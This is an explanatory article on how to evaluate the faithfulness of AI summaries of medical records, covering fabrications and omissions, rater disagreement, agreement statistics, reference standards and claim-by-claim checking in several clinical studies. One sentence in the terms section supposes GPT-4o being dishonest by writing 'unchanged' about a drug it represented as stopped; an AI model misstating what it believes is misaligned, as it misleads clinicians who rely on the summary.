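# Evaluating the faithfulness of AI summaries when expert raters disagree

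## What a faithful summary is and why experts disagree about it

Hospitals have begun to use large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize long medical records. A summary can leave out something the next doctor needs, or state something that appears nowhere in the record. Either mistake can spread because, as Ekstrom (2026) points out in *Beyond Time Saved*, clinical notes guide handovers between staff, billing codes and later decisions about care. To learn how often such mistakes happen, hospitals and researchers usually ask physicians to compare summaries with the records and mark the errors, but the physicians often mark different things.

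Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) describe a small example of this disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, a Belgian study in which 31 clinicians rated discharge-letter summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One letter included vitamin D in the patient's drugs on admission but not in the list at discharge. GPT-4o's summary listed vitamin D as "unchanged". Some raters called this a hallucination because vitamin D was not on the discharge list, while others did not consider it one.

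Both sides have a reasonable argument. Nothing in the discharge list supports "unchanged", but a doctor writing a discharge letter may not recopy a supplement that nobody changed, in which case "unchanged" is a correct guess. The study defines a hallucination as information not present in the original text. That definition doesn't settle the disagreement, because the letter mentions vitamin D without giving its status at discharge.

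### The terms

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports and includes the source's important information. The source, or source record, is the set of notes, results or transcripts that the model summarized. A fabrication, also called a hallucination or confabulation, is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. An omission is information in the source that the summary should have included but did not.

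That "should" makes omissions hard to rate. A rater who suspects a fabrication can search the source for support, though the vitamin D case suggests that this will not always settle the disagreement. Searching the source cannot establish an omission, because every summary leaves out nearly everything and the rater has to decide what should have been included. Deschepper and colleagues counted only missing information that was "clinically relevant", which is reasonable, but each clinician still has to decide what counts as relevant.

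A faithful summary can be false. If a nurse typed the wrong dose into the record, a summary that repeats the dose is faithful but wrong. This is a practical worry. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared doctors' and nurses' notes with recordings of the visits and often found statements in the notes that they could not verify from the transcripts.

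A statement is honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true, whether or not it is accurate. GPT-4o was dishonest if it represented the vitamin D as stopped and wrote "unchanged" anyway, but it made an honest mistake if it misread the list.

The reference standard is whatever an evaluator treats as the truth when marking a summary right or wrong. Very often it is the experts' own verdict, and the modest term suits it. *Interrater agreement of multi-professional case review as reference standard*, a study of palliative care, uses the term for the judgement of expert teams and rejects "gold standard" on the grounds that such a judgement cannot be free of error. For the vitamin D entry, a majority vote of the clinicians would make a usable reference standard, but the "truth" about the entry could then change with the choice of clinicians.

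Reliability is whether repeated ratings give the same answer, and validity is whether that answer is right. Thirty-one clinicians who all miss the same allergy on page 40 agree perfectly, but they are all wrong. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that validity is often hard to assess when raters grade the quality of an X-ray or scan, because there is no reference standard to compare the grades with, so researchers concentrate on reliability. People who evaluate summaries often lack a reference standard too, so high agreement among their raters is useful but weaker evidence of validity than it may seem.

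### Two older practices

Physicians were judging patient records long before language models summarised them. In chart review, they read a record after the fact to judge what happened or how good the care was. Researchers who study medical error rely on it heavily, and Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, still call it the gold standard of their field, while acknowledging that clinical judgement is inherent in it. In implicit review, physicians judge by their own expertise, while in explicit review they apply a checklist of written criteria. Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, explain that reviewers with a checklist generally agree more but miss subtler faults, and that the choice of criteria can introduce bias. Implicit review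 lets an experienced clinician catch a problem that nobody thought to list. To compare weekend and weekday hospital care, Bion and colleagues chose a form in between, structured implicit review, in which reviewers write short judgements and give ratings within a set template. Anyone checking an AI summary faces the same choice. "Does the summary list the patient's allergies?" is an explicit question, and "Is anything important missing?" is an implicit one. In both chart review and summary checking, a physician has to judge a long record without an answer key, so the history of chart review offers a fair first guess at how far physicians will agree about summaries.

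The other practice is scoring clinical notes on a documentation quality instrument, a standard form that covers several qualities. On a widely used one, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), raters score how up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent a note is, each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). An accurate note is one that is true and free of incorrect information, and a thorough note documents all the issues that matter to the patient, so these two items come close to fabrication and omission. The form was designed for notes by doctors, but researchers now use it on AI text. The physicians and psychologists in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* rated AI-written notes on a modified version, and *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality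 Instrument* (2025) presents an adaptation for AI summaries, the PDSQI-9, with new items on citations and stigmatizing language. The PDSQI-9 ties "accurate" to faithfulness and fabrication, and "thorough" to omission. But its one-line definition of "accurate" is still about whether the summary is true, so a rater who finds a wrong dose correctly copied from the record cannot tell from that definition what score to give.

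### Where disagreement comes from

When two competent people rate the same statement differently, there are four likely explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Raters may disagree because one of them overlooked something in a long medical record. The PDSQI-9 study cites a finding that one in five hospital patients arrives with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick*, some 206,000 words. The sets of notes in the study were far shorter, with a median of about 3,000 words, but the physicians' scores for thoroughness still varied more as the notes grew longer. Overlooked passages would produce that pattern, though longer notes also give raters more to disagree about.

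Raters may disagree because they read the instruction differently. In the Belgian study, the prompt told GPT-4o to "show temporary medication", and clinicians judged whether the summaries complied. The phrase could cover an antibiotic course that the patient finished in hospital, or only drugs to take at home for a limited time. Deschepper and colleagues found that the clinicians interpreted it in different ways, which lowered agreement even when the model's output was not incorrect. Rating scales cause the same problem. Geijer and colleagues warn that two raters can see the same quality in a text and still give it a 3 and a 4 because they understand the steps of the scale differently. Weiner and colleagues dropped the "useful" item from the PDQI-9 because they found it unclear how to apply the phrase "extremely relevant".

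Sometimes the record is ambiguous, which seems the best explanation of the vitamin D dispute. A drug can be absent from a discharge list because the doctor stopped it, forgot it, or had no change to report, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone. Two careful raters with identical instructions can interpret the omission in opposite ways.

Raters also value information differently. Suppose GPT-4o had left vitamin D out of the summary. A general practitioner who will be renewing the patient's prescriptions might count that as an omission, while a surgeon might prefer the shorter list. Both would have read the same lines and understood them the same way, and would disagree only about what a summary is for.

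Training can do much to keep raters from overlooking passages and misreading instructions. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) describes training for physicians who were to read the charts of patients who had died and judge whether better care could have prevented the death. The trainers wanted any remaining disagreement to be mainly a matter of opinion, not the result of a misunderstood form or information overlooked elsewhere in the chart. The American reviewers trained for a day, and the British reviewers for a full day and a half-day, with practice reviews at home in between. Tired readers will still skip lines however long they train, so a second reader is probably a better safeguard against such lapses than a longer course. If an instruction is badly worded, rewriting it makes more sense than training people around it.

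Training raters cannot make an ambiguous record clear. A trainer can set a convention that a drug missing from the discharge list, such as vitamin D, has "status unknown", and raters who follow it will always mark "unchanged" as a fabrication. They will agree more often, but the record still won't show whether the patient is taking vitamin D. Such conventions are often useful, as long as they are published with the error rate, because a different convention would have produced a different rate.

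Differences in values are even harder to deal with. A written list of items that every summary must contain will suppress them, but it has the drawback that Bion and colleagues attribute to checklists in general. If a training session persuades the surgeon to adopt the general practitioner's view, the two will agree, but there will be no new evidence about which view was better. It may be wiser to decide who will read the summaries and use those readers' standard of what is important.

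An evaluator often cannot tell which explanation applies, because a mark alone doesn't show the rater's reason. Even the vitamin D split could have another cause, such as a rater skipping the admission list or thinking a supplement too trivial to flag. The obvious remedy is to ask raters for the passage they relied on and a brief explanation. Deschepper and colleagues did ask, but so many raters departed from the instructions for marking errors that the team could not analyse the explanations systematically. Raters evidently need practice in explaining their scores as well as in scoring.

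### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two physicians judge whether the source supports each of the same 100 claims, where a claim is a single statement from a summary that a rater can check on its own.

| | Second physician: yes | Second physician: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
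| First physician: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two physicians agree that 40 claims are supported and 40 are unsupported, and they split on the other 20, so percent agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each physician rated half the claims as supported. If both had answered at random at that rate, they would have agreed on "supported" for about a quarter of the claims (0.5 × 0.5) and on "unsupported" for another quarter, for 50% agreement.

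Kappa is a coefficient that corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Here the physicians disagreed on 20% of the claims, compared with the 50% expected from coin-tossing. That is two-fifths of the disagreement expected by chance, so kappa is 1 minus two-fifths, or 0.6. It would be the same whether all 20 disagreements came from careless reading or from unclear records.

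The example is deliberately balanced. In most real summaries, supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones, and kappa can then be low even though the raters seldom differ. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so it stays high in such cases and equals kappa when both answers are equally common. For scores on a scale, such as the 1 to 5 of the PDQI-9, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. The ICC can describe either a single rater or the average of many.

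## Choosing what the summary is checked against

Two physicians who check the same summary against different documents may disagree even if both read carefully. One who reads only the progress notes may accept a sentence that the other marks as false after also reading the drug charts. An evaluator therefore needs to choose the reference standard before choosing raters or a rating form. Evaluators usually choose from four standards.

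| Reference standard | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Fabrications, and omissions of anything in the record | Mistakes already in the record, and events nobody wrote down | For most summaries of existing records |
| Recording of the encounter | Differences between the text and what people said or visibly did | Silent observations, the doctor's reasoning, and anything outside the recording | For notes that an AI drafts from a conversation, and for auditing the record |
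| Physician-written summary | Possible omissions | The physician's own mistakes and omissions | As a list of facts to look up in the record, never alone |
| Panel's consensus | Omissions that matter, and misreadings of ambiguous passages | Whatever the whole panel overlooks or has no means of knowing | For questions of importance and interpretation |

### Errors in the record itself

Checking the summary against the source record suits most evaluations because the record is usually all the model had, but it cannot reveal mistakes in the record itself. To measure how common those mistakes are, researchers need independent evidence of what happened between doctor and patient.

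Saul Weiner and colleagues obtained such evidence in 2020 by sending eight trained actors, each playing one of four cases, to visit 36 physicians unannounced while concealed equipment recorded the sound. A separate team led by Michael Weiner reported the results in a 2024 paper. Over 105 visits, the physicians left 455 findings out of their notes and documented 181 falsely, or about four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit. The count of false entries is fairly reliable because an actor playing a set case, unlike a real patient, has a known medical history.

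In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had trained observers follow nine resident physicians through 180 visits with real patients in two emergency departments. Two audio recorders were also in the room. The residents believed they were in a time-and-motion study, so they had no reason to write more careful notes than usual. The researchers checked each note's review of systems, which lists the body systems the doctor asked about, and its physical examination. They could confirm 755 of 1,961 entries in the review of systems (38.5%) and 760 of 1,429 checkable entries in the examination (53.2%).

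Some of that gap comes from the method. More than half the notes said that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored these blanket statements, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed examination steps that a physician would notice, and they did not see every contact with the patient.

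But the unconfirmed entries were spread unevenly. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, the observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat. The doctors probably examined the regions relevant to the complaint and let a template fill in the rest. Berdahl and colleagues point to automatically inserted text and to American payment rules that tied reimbursement to documentation. A summary that includes "throat normal" for such a patient is faithful to the note, even though quite possibly nobody examined the throat.

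Hospital wards have the opposite problem more often. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward-round encounters at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes, which junior doctors usually write. They identified 1,230 major points, defined as those likely to affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if unrecorded. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly, contradicted 4.1% and omitted 28.3%. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% depending on the intern, so a summarization model checked against the notes could look equally faithful on two wards whose notes differ greatly in quality.

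Older comparisons also suggest that records leave out more than they invent. The 2009 systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a study in which researchers used audio recordings to check whether doctors had advised patients to stop smoking. The record mentioned the advice in 31% of the visits where the doctor gave it and in about 1% of the visits where the doctor did not. Templates probably explain why Berdahl and colleagues found so much overstatement. A rater who has only the record cannot detect omissions or overstatements in it.

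### How copied text makes a summary faithful and false

Doctors often write today's note by copying from yesterday's, so a statement can stay in the notes after it stops being true. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, examined this in an American intensive care unit. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes by resident physicians with drug administration records, orders, laboratory results and radiology reports. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

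One note read "holding quetiapine", meaning the team had paused this antipsychotic, but the administration record showed that the patient was still receiving it. Another read "No new imaging", copied from a note two days older, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. A model that reads only the notes and writes "quetiapine on hold" has summarized them faithfully but misinformed the next doctor.

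Copying can also make a false statement look well supported. A rater who searches the notes for quetiapine may find the same phrase on four consecutive days and count it as four confirmations, even though one person wrote it and others pasted it.

The 86% figure needs some caution. A single reviewer made all the judgements, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic order missing from the plan, which a doctor typing from scratch could also have made. Only outdated statements, 58 of the 521 errors, became more frequent as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Copying clearly carries old facts forward, but it may not have caused most of the errors the reviewer found.

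The same data suggest a partial remedy. Some documents in a medical record are more reliable than others, and for some questions, such as whether a nurse gave a drug, one document is much better evidence than the rest. An evaluator can ask raters whether the model's input supports a claim and then, for a few high-risk items such as drugs and dates, whether the claim matches the structured data. The evaluator should keep the two results separate, because only the first question measures the model's faithfulness.

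### When a recording is the better standard

Recordings work best for checking AI scribes, which draft a note from the conversation between doctor and patient. The transcript is the scribe's source, so a rater can check the note's faithfulness and much of its truth at once. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used this design in 2024 with the now-old GPT-4 in *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*. They took 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, generated notes under 18 configurations and had doctors compare the 450 notes with the transcripts. The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.5%) as hallucinations and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

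A transcript is a weaker standard for checking a physician's note, because the physician also used their eyes and hands. Berdahl and colleagues set aside phrases such as "respirations unlabored", since a doctor can observe breathing without doing anything an onlooker would notice. About 16% of the body systems in the examination notes had only such entries. Michael Weiner's team gave their 49 notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, although nearly half contained unverifiable statements. Raters working from recordings need a "cannot tell" option, or they will count a doctor's silent observations as fabrications.

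Recordings are also hard to get. Three of the twelve emergency residents withdrew their data over privacy concerns when they learned the real purpose of the study. A three-week hospital stay can't be recorded in full.

### Why a physician's summary is a poor answer key

Physicians who write discharge summaries know things that are not in the notes. Scoring an AI's summary by its resemblance to the physician's is therefore a flawed way to use the large numbers of physician-written summaries that hospitals already hold.

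Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much this matters. They gave the notes from 200 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records, to two language models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medically trained Med42-v2-70B. Each model wrote a discharge summary for every admission. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, then split the physicians' and the models' summaries into single facts and checked whether the notes supported each fact and whether the other summary contained it. GPT-OSS could count a fact as supported only if it found every meaningful detail of that fact in the notes and quoted the passage.

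The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, and the notes supported 6,301 of them, or 18.8%. For the two models the supported shares were 65.4% and 63.5%. A model that reproduced every supported fact perfectly would therefore still miss four-fifths of the answer key. The counts for Llama show what would happen to an evaluator who had only the physicians' summaries:

| Facts on which the summaries differed | Notes support the fact | No support found |
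|---|---|---|
| In the physician's summary, missing from Llama's | 4,210 | 26,705 |
| In Llama's summary, missing from the physician's | 3,574 | 2,657 |

This evaluator would count 30,915 omissions, but Llama's input had no identifiable support for 86% of the omitted facts. The evaluator might also call the 6,231 additions fabrications, although the notes supported 57% of them.

Automatic scores based on shared wording have the same weakness. Dua and colleagues computed the overlap between each pair of summaries as

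overlap = *M* / (*R* + *G* − *M*),

where *R* and *G* are the numbers of facts in the physician's and the generated summary, and *M* is the average of the matches counted in each direction. They did this separately for supported and unsupported facts, and Llama averaged 0.255 and 0.030. ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the overlap on supported facts but 0.49 with the overlap on unsupported ones. A high ROUGE-L score was thus a poor sign that the model had picked the same facts out of the notes as the physician.

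The unsupported 81% may still be accurate, and some of it was recorded outside the notes. Physicians settle follow-up plans and drug changes at discharge, and they talk to the patient. They also read laboratory results and drug orders, which Dua and colleagues did not include, so a potassium level would count as unsupported unless someone had also typed it into a note. Because the models could read only a limited length of text, the team kept the earliest notes for 86 admissions and cut the rest, which may have removed the notes closest to discharge. That cut does not explain the result, because the supported share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions with complete notes.

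The labels are probably good enough for the conclusion. Clinicians agreed with 19 of the 20 support labels they checked. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged a sample of 797 facts without seeing the labels, agreed with about 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "no support" ones. If Opus were right whenever the two models differed, and the labels' error rates were the same for physicians' facts as for the rest of the sample, the supported share would rise to about 28%. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, cite an earlier estimate that up to 39% of discharge summary content comes from external documents or the clinician's inference, about half the share Dua and colleagues found. The share presumably depends a good deal on which documents count as the record.

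The physicians' notes in the cardiac surgery study were sometimes wrong. Gao and colleagues built a system that summarizes the hospital stays of coronary bypass patients. Fifteen cardiac surgeons rated the same ten AI summaries from 1 to 5, with the physician's note for each patient alongside. They gave 17 scores of 1 and 18 scores of 2 for correctness. Most of these low scores, 14 of the 1s and 12 of the 2s, went to summaries that appeared to have the wrong postoperative day (the number of days since the operation).

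Gao and colleagues then compared the day counts with the dates of admission, surgery and discharge in the structured record. They found wrong day counts in four of the ten physicians' notes but in none of the ten AI summaries. They think the inconsistencies in the physicians' notes made the AI summaries look wrong. If they are right, the AI summaries received about three-quarters of their low correctness scores for disagreeing with a faulty reference.

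The surgeons' level of agreement did not reveal this. Of the five qualities they rated, correctness had the highest intraclass correlation, 0.77 for the average of all fifteen surgeons' ratings. They all worked from the same misleading notes, which may even have helped them agree.

The audit warrants some caution. The people who carried it out had built the system, which worked from the same structured data as the audit, so a wrong date in that data would have passed unnoticed. The audit also covered only day counts, and some of the other low scores may have been fair. In one case, the system changed "IV amio and lopressor" to "amiodarone". Gao and colleagues describe this as standardized wording, but Lopressor is a brand name for metoprolol, a different drug, so the summary left out a treatment. A language model and some manual checks flagged physicians' date errors in 288 of 4,538 notes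 (6.35%). Gao and colleagues regard that rate as a lower bound, and the four out of ten found in the audit comes from too small a sample to compare with it.

A rater can still use a physician's summary to look for omissions. The rater would look up each of its facts in the record and consider as possible omissions only those the model could have found. For Llama, that would have reduced 30,915 apparent omissions to 4,210 candidates, many perhaps too minor to matter.

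### What a panel can settle

A panel's members know only what is in the documents everyone else reads, so their consensus is a standard for judgement more than for fact. Treloar and colleagues needed judgement to decide which omissions were major before counting them, so a senior clinician graded each point from the ward rounds, other clinicians reviewed the grades, and they resolved conflicts by discussion. A panel could also set the convention for ambiguous entries such as the vitamin D in the Belgian letter.

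It matters who decides the final labels. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, at least two doctors labelled each note, and then a senior clinician on the team reviewed the labels and made them consistent. Most of the team, including the lead author, worked for Tortus AI, which ran the annotation platform. The 1.5% hallucination rate therefore depends partly on the judgement of one experienced clinician who was not independent. An outside clinician would have been a better choice for the final review.

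A panel also cannot make up for poor documents. If the fifteen surgeons had met to discuss the postoperative days using only the physicians' notes, they would probably have confirmed one another's mistake. A panel should have the source record and rule on importance and ambiguity after someone has looked up the facts.

### Fixing the standard before rating begins

It is better to write these decisions down before checking any claims. An evaluator who postpones them will end up making them one disputed claim at a time, while able to see how each choice changes the error rate.

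1. **Fix the documents.** List the types of note and structured data that count as the source, and give every rater the same set. To compare models, use exactly the text that the models received. To test a complete hospital product, use the full record, so that a fact the software cut for length counts as an omission. Keep the physician's own summary away from raters while they judge support.

2. **Fix the cut-off time.** A summary from noon cannot include a result from three o'clock. Grattan and colleagues judged each note against the 24 hours before its final revision. Dua and colleagues found that 5 of their 2,265 notes dated from after discharge, and removing them barely changed the supported share (18.80% to 18.71%). The effect could be much larger for a summary in the middle of an intensive care stay, when a drug may stop and restart within a day.

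3. **Fix the rule for contradictory notes.** Rank the documents by question: the administration record for whether the patient received a drug, the structured timeline for dates, the radiology report for scans. If the model had both the notes and the administration record, "quetiapine on hold" is then an error. If it had only the notes, the claim is faithful and the mistake belongs in a separate count of errors in the record. Where no document outranks another, raters should mark the source as contradictory and not pick a side.

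4. **Try the rules on a few records.** Have two raters apply them to a handful of summaries that will not count towards the result, and ask them to cite the passage behind each mark. If they cite different documents for the same claim, the ranking needs another line.

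## Judging fabrications claim by claim

Once the evaluator has settled which documents to use, raters can look for fabrications. Someone splits the summary into claims, and a rater searches the source record for evidence on each one, then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. This is more careful than having a rater read the summary and mark whatever looks wrong, because then nobody would know which statements the rater had checked and which had merely sounded plausible.

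Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had clinicians check thousands of statements about hospital patients against the patients' records. The clinicians labeled a statement "supported" if the record fully supported it, "not supported" if the record contradicted it or only partly supported it, and "not addressed" if the record didn't mention the matter.

A rater can prove that a claim is supported by quoting a passage, but showing that it is "not addressed" requires searching the whole source and finding nothing. A text search for "vomiting", for example, will miss a note that says "emesis". So when one rater labels a claim "supported" and another labels it "not addressed", it makes sense to show the second rater the first rater's passage, which will settle some of these disagreements.

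### Why a sentence is too large a unit

One AI summary in the VeriFact study describes a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. A language model split its six sentences into 30 claims. The first sentence contains nine: the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, three symptoms and four earlier conditions. VeriFact's automated judge found support for seven. It labelled a history of cardiomyopathy "not supported" and the vomiting "not addressed".

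A rater who must give that whole sentence one label has no good choice. The definitions count partial support as "not supported", which puts a sentence with seven correct claims in the same category as one the record flatly contradicts. Another rater may decide the sentence is essentially right and mark it "supported".

The third sentence is shorter but no easier to judge: "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." The automated judge found support for the vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. But according to the nursing notes, staff intubated the patient for a procedure. A rater who checks only whether the patient had both treatments will accept the sentence, while a rater who also checks the reason will flag it. If the sentence is split into two claims, the raters can at least see what they disagree about.

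Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences from physician-written summaries could not be true or false, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, though some were instructions or questions. When a language model rewrote the same text as claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

The instructions for splitting text into facts can be short. Dua and colleagues told their model to give each fact one subject and one main relation, value or event, and to separate the items in a list. Each fact had to make sense on its own and keep any negation, date or number that mattered. They also told the model not to add or infer anything.

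### Errors that the splitting creates

Language models don't always follow such instructions well. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including CT scans and an echocardiogram, as showing no sign of three conditions. The splitter paired tests with conditions and produced the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. A careful rater will find no such result in the record and mark the claim as unsupported, which counts the splitter's mistake against the summarizing model.

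A claim can also lose the context that made it true. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on general fact-checking, cites findings that aggressive splitting strips context and adds noise. It describes a conflict between isolating a fact and restoring enough context to preserve its meaning. Its remedy is to score the evidence for each piece against the full claim. Human raters can do something similar if they see the original sentence next to the claim. The VeriFact clinicians saw one statement at a time, without the surrounding text. This kept them from knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it, but also from working out what a badly split claim had meant.

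Different models also split the same text differently. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had language models break 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. Clinicians who reviewed part of the output found that quality varied widely, and that Google's Gemini produced relevant and correct facts while Meta's Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. In the 2024 preprint of *FactEHR*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini produced more facts per sentence than Gemini for every type of note, but a higher count did not necessarily mean better facts.

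These differences affect the error rate, because its denominator is the number of claims. The cholangitis summary has support for 27 of its 30 claims but for only four of its six sentences. An evaluator who compares two summarizers should therefore use one splitter for both, have a clinician correct the nonsensical claims before rating begins, and give every rater the same list. Changing the splitter later takes a lot of work. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) warn in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the public release of the VeriFact data, that any other way of splitting the text needs new labels.

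### How often the VeriFact clinicians agreed

The study covers 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the same database that Dua and colleagues used. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by a physician and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. The researchers split each account into sentences and, separately, into claims. This gave 4,182 sentences and 9,108 claims, a total of 13,290 statements, which the study calls propositions. The public release of August 2026 has 13,070 statements, but the agreement figures below are for the original set.

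Twenty-five clinicians each labelled statements for 12 patients, and every statement received three labels. The work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per label. The median AI summary contained 28 claims, so at that speed three clinicians would spend a combined total of nearly three and a half hours on one summary, which few hospitals will want to do often.

The percentages below are averages over all pairs of clinicians.

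| Statements included | AI-written, claims | AI-written, sentences | Physician-written, claims | Physician-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| At least one clinician chose "supported" | 88.7% | 84.9% | 75.5% | 65.8% |
| At least one chose "not supported" | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| At least one chose "not addressed" | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

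Clinicians disagreed most about statements that the notes didn't support, whether physicians or Llama had written them. Physicians wrote more of these statements because, as in Dua and colleagues' study, they drew on knowledge from outside the notes. The lower agreement on their text therefore doesn't show that they write less clearly than Llama.

Agreement was higher on claims than on sentences, but part of that gain comes simply from counting smaller units. Suppose two raters differ only about the cardiomyopathy in the cholangitis summary. They may disagree completely if they rate the first sentence as a whole, but they agree on eight of its nine claims if they rate each one separately. In the "not supported" row, agreement on claims is only one to three percentage points higher than on sentences, so splitting sentences into claims did little to increase agreement about unsupported statements.

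The figures in that row are all close to one third, for a reason that has to do with averaging over pairs. Three raters form three pairs. If all three choose "not supported", all the pairs agree and the statement scores 1. If they split two to one, only one pair agrees and it scores 1/3. If they choose three different labels, it scores 0. Let *u* be the share of unanimous statements in the row and *t* the share with three different labels. The average agreement *A* is then

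*A* = *u* + (1 − *u* − *t*)/3, which gives *u* = (3*A* − 1 + *t*)/2.

The three clinicians gave 478 statements three different labels. One of the three labels was always "not supported", so all 478 are among the 3,402 statements in this row, and *t* is 14%. Since *A* is between 31.4% and 34.0%, *u* is roughly 4% to 8%. The three clinicians therefore agreed on "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of the statements that any of them gave that label.

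The row exaggerates the disagreement because it leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted, and those are the easy agreements. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims lack support, and each of three raters independently flags 80% of those 50 and, by mistake, 2% of the rest. Any two raters would agree on about 95% of all claims. But at least one of the three would flag about 105 claims, and on those, any two would agree only about 50% of the time on average. The same selection also lowered Gwet's AC1, which was between 0.00 and 0.09 in this row.

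Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The raters in the invented example would be unanimous on about a quarter of the flagged claims, several times the share in VeriFact. Having two negative labels accounts for some of the rest. For 2,455 of the 13,290 statements, no clinician chose "supported". All three agreed that the record did not fully back the statement, but if one wrote "not addressed" and two wrote "not supported", the study counted a disagreement. The two labels are hard to tell apart. The automated judge's stated reason for labelling the cardiomyopathy "not supported" was that its evidence did not mention the condition, which sounds more like "not addressed". An evaluator who only wants to count fabrications can merge the labels, as Chung and colleagues did in part of their analysis. Contradictions are still worth recording separately, because a statement that conflicts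 with the record needs correcting, while an unmentioned one may be new information.

Raters also disagree about which statements to flag when they have only one negative label. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool that marks doubtful sentences for review, two clinicians independently checked AI summaries. They gave the same answer for 218 of 228 sentences (96%) from summaries of hospital stays. But one clinician flagged 12 sentences as hallucinated and the other flagged 6, and only 4 sentences were on both lists. They agreed more about which sentences to flag in summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, where at least one of them flagged 36 of 465 sentences and both flagged 24. The conversations averaged 52 sentences and the hospital notes 115, so there was less source text to overlook. With 15 or 16 documents in each group, the difference could also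 be partly due to chance.

The VeriFact researchers settled most disagreements by majority vote. Two more physicians labelled the 478 three-way splits, and a third joined them for discussion when those two disagreed. Chung and colleagues describe the resulting labels as a reference standard for the average clinician's judgement, which is reasonable. The labels are weaker evidence that any particular flagged claim is a fabrication, since one of the three clinicians often disagreed.

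### When an inference counts as a fabrication

Fabrication is hardest to define when a summary infers something its source doesn't state, though neither study counted how many of its disputes were about inference. For example, a summary might say that a confused patient with cirrhosis has hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver failure can cause, although nobody in the source named that diagnosis. Most doctors would think of it, so a permissive rater will accept it as competent medicine, but a strict rater will call it a fabrication.

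In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected major heart attacks to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Speech recognition software transcribed each call and GPT-4o summarized the transcript. For each call, two resident physicians from a group of seven listened to the recording and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucination. The researchers defined a hallucination as information that the rater could not verify in the audio.

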